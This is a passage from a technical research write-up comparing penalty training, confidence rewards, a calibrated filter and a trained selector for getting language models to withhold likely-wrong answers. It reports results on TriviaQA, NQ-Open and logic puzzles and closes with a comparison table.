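| Filter without the fitted formula | 71.0% / 35.7% / −7.5 | 50.7% / 70.4% / −22.9 |
| Filter | 20.2% / 23.0% / 2.4 | 10.7% / 63.6% / −3.1 |
| Selector | 30.9% / 14.5% / 4.2 | 9.5% / 43.0% / −1.2 |

The selector and the second penalty variant answered almost the same share of TriviaQA questions (30.9% and 31.0%), so their error rates can be compared directly. The selector got 14.5% of its answers wrong, while the penalty variant got 25.7% wrong.

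However, the selector learned from 2,000 questions and each penalty run from only 504, because the researchers had halved the penalty runs to save time. A longer penalty run might have done better. The selector still took less time to train. Its three runs took about 1.9 hours, plus 1.8 hours to prepare the answers and the original model's judgements, while the 12 penalty runs took about 2 hours each.

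The evidence for the selector's advantage over the filter is stronger, since both judged the same answers. On TriviaQA the advantage was 1.8 points per hundred questions (99% confidence interval 1.0 to 2.6), and it appeared in all three runs. At the lower threshold, both released about 40% of the answers, but 16% of those the selector released were wrong, compared with 23% for the filter. At the higher threshold, the selector released 21% of the answers, and 89% of those were correct, while the filter released only two answers out of 2,000.

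Having more marked answers does not explain this. When the researchers also used the 8,000 marked answers to fit a formula for the original model's judgement, the results hardly changed. The formula could only rescale that judgement, whereas the selector could learn new signs of error from the wording of a question and its answer.

The comparisons between penalty variants were inconclusive. Varying the reward with the threshold stated in the prompt, rather than keeping the reward fixed, raised the TriviaQA score by 3.6 points on average. But the 99% interval ran from −2.2 to 8.4, and the fixed reward scored higher in one of the three runs. When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage fell by 2.0 points with the varying reward and by 2.2 points with the fixed one, so the small response to the prompt didn't depend on varying the reward.

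Penalty training outperformed a binary reward in an earlier round of this project, which used different questions and thresholds. It scored 16.7 points higher on TriviaQA and 30.9 points higher on NQ-Open. However, it did not clearly beat the calibrated filter, which requires no change to the model.

On NQ-Open, every method scored below zero. The researchers had fitted the filter and the selector on TriviaQA, and a confidence of 65% evidently meant a lower chance of being correct on NQ-Open. The selector did rank NQ-Open answers better than the original model's judgement did, with a separation of 0.79 compared with 0.65, but this was of limited help because the cutoff was apparently in the wrong place.

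Strict grading also lowered the scores. The grader accepted only answers that matched a reference text, and a review of 150 replies found that it had marked 40 correct answers wrong. After these corrections, the selector's NQ-Open score was −0.4, with a 95% interval of −1.5 to 0.6, so the selector may be no worse than refusing every question. One person did the review, starting from labels proposed by ChatGPT.

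Unlike RLCR, the selector leaves the answering model unchanged. The experiment supports separating answers from decisions about them, but it does not test whether a model can learn to report its own confidence.

### When errors are very costly

The strongest results for penalty training come from logic puzzles. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, a model trained with λ = 10 scored 0.559 points per puzzle when each error lost 20 points. That score would be hard to match with confidence training. If a confidence-trained model gave 60 right answers per hundred puzzles, it could give only about 0.2 wrong ones, or one error in roughly 300 answers.

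Such accuracy requires fine distinctions near the top of the scale, which the Brier score does little to encourage. If an answer has a 95% chance of being right and the model states 99%, its average Brier loss rises by only 0.04², or 0.0016. Yet at a penalty of 99, releasing that answer loses an average of 4 points. The same overstatement raises the average logarithmic loss by about 0.04, roughly 26 times as much, so the logarithmic score may suit severe penalties better. Coarse rounding also hides these distinctions. A penalty of 20 sets a threshold of 95.2%, and a model that reports confidence in steps of 10 percentage points could pass it only by stating 100%.

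These are reasons to expect penalties to do well here, but they do not replace a direct test. The main experiments in *Honesty over Accuracy* compare penalty-trained models with one another and with majority voting, which takes a model's most common answer over several attempts as its final answer. For the model trained without a penalty, voting over 64 attempts raised the share of right answers from 85% to 88% and lowered the share of wrong answers from 14.5% to 12%. With a penalty of 20 for each wrong answer, that model would still score about −1.5 points per puzzle after voting.

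Voting is a weak baseline because that model almost always answers. A better baseline would measure confidence by the share of attempts that give the same answer, and withhold the answer when that share is low.

### What a penalty does to calibration

A three-way reward does not depend on stated confidence, so any effect on calibration is indirect. Wei and colleagues report that training with a penalty makes models more confident in their correct answers. This doesn't establish that the models are better calibrated, because a model that became more confident in all its answers would show the same change.

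Abstention can also make calibration look better than it is. When Llama answered from memory in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, its accuracy on answered questions rose from 38% to 60% after penalty training. If it had stated 90% confidence in every answer both before and after training, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have shrunk from 52 to 30 points, although its confidence estimates were no better. An evaluator can avoid this by also making the model answer the questions it declined and state its confidence in those answers.

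Wu and colleagues found that confidence training greatly improved calibration, but they compared it with a binary reward, not a penalty. Their figures can still be used to calculate how useful the confidence was at λ = 1. They report how often a model either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one, using a threshold of 50%. Subtracting the share of questions to which its answer was wrong, withheld or not, gives the score in the table, in points per hundred questions.

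| Training | BeyondAIME (very hard mathematics) | SimpleQA (obscure facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −37 | −80 |
| Binary reward | −25 | – |
| Confidence, Brier | 18 | −40 |
| Binary reward, confidence from the critic | 18 | −73 |

On mathematics, the subject used in training, confidence training turned a large loss into a clear gain. On SimpleQA, the Brier version halved the loss but still did much worse than a model that always refused.

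The same project's failure with penalties stated in the prompt is weak evidence against penalties in general, because those runs used GRPO with division by the standard deviation, while most of the confidence versions used PPO.

The RLEC model states no confidence, so He and colleagues measured whether it met its accuracy targets instead of measuring calibration error. They also estimated an implied confidence from how often it abstained at each target. For example, if a model declines 30% of questions at a target of 0.6 and 36% at 0.7, 6% of the questions count as having a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7. At 30B, this implied confidence was slightly more spread out than the confidence RLCR stated. The estimate describes whole sets of questions, so it can't show whether the model was more confident in its correct answers.

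A direct test would start from one model, train one copy with a penalty and another with a confidence reward, and then require the original and both copies to answer every question and state their confidence as a percentage. Che and colleagues did part of this when they forced their penalty-trained model to answer and found that it had kept its knowledge. Forced answers alone can't show whether it could also have reported a suitable confidence.

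### The methods side by side

The coverage and calibration figures below come from different models and questions, so they illustrate each method but can't be used to rank the methods. The last two rows use results for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA.

| Method | Part that learns | Who sets the threshold | Effect on coverage | Effect on calibration | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | The model's answers and its choice to abstain | The developer, before training | Falls, for example from 85% to about 52% for Llama answering from memory | Stated confidence has no effect on the reward | Can end in refusing almost everything |
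| Penalty stated in the prompt (RLEC) | The same, for many penalties at once | The user, in each prompt | Falls from about 81% to 51% as the target rises from 0.1 to 0.9 (4B) | No stated confidence; accuracy meets most targets in mathematics | Misses targets on obscure facts by more than 35 points |
| Confidence reward (RLCR) | The model's answers and its stated confidence | Whoever applies the rule, after training | Stays at 100% until the rule withholds answers | Calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.37 for a binary reward | Overconfident on obscure facts; can report confidence in coarse steps |
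| Calibrated filter | Two constants that adjust the model's judgement of its own answer | Whoever applies the rule, after training | 20%, averaged over two thresholds | Brier score improves from 0.31 to 0.19 | Releases almost nothing at a threshold of 0.85 |
| Trained selector | A separate judge of finished answers | Whoever applies the rule, after training | 31%, averaged over the same thresholds | Brier score of 0.15 | No clear gain over always abstaining on NQ-Open |
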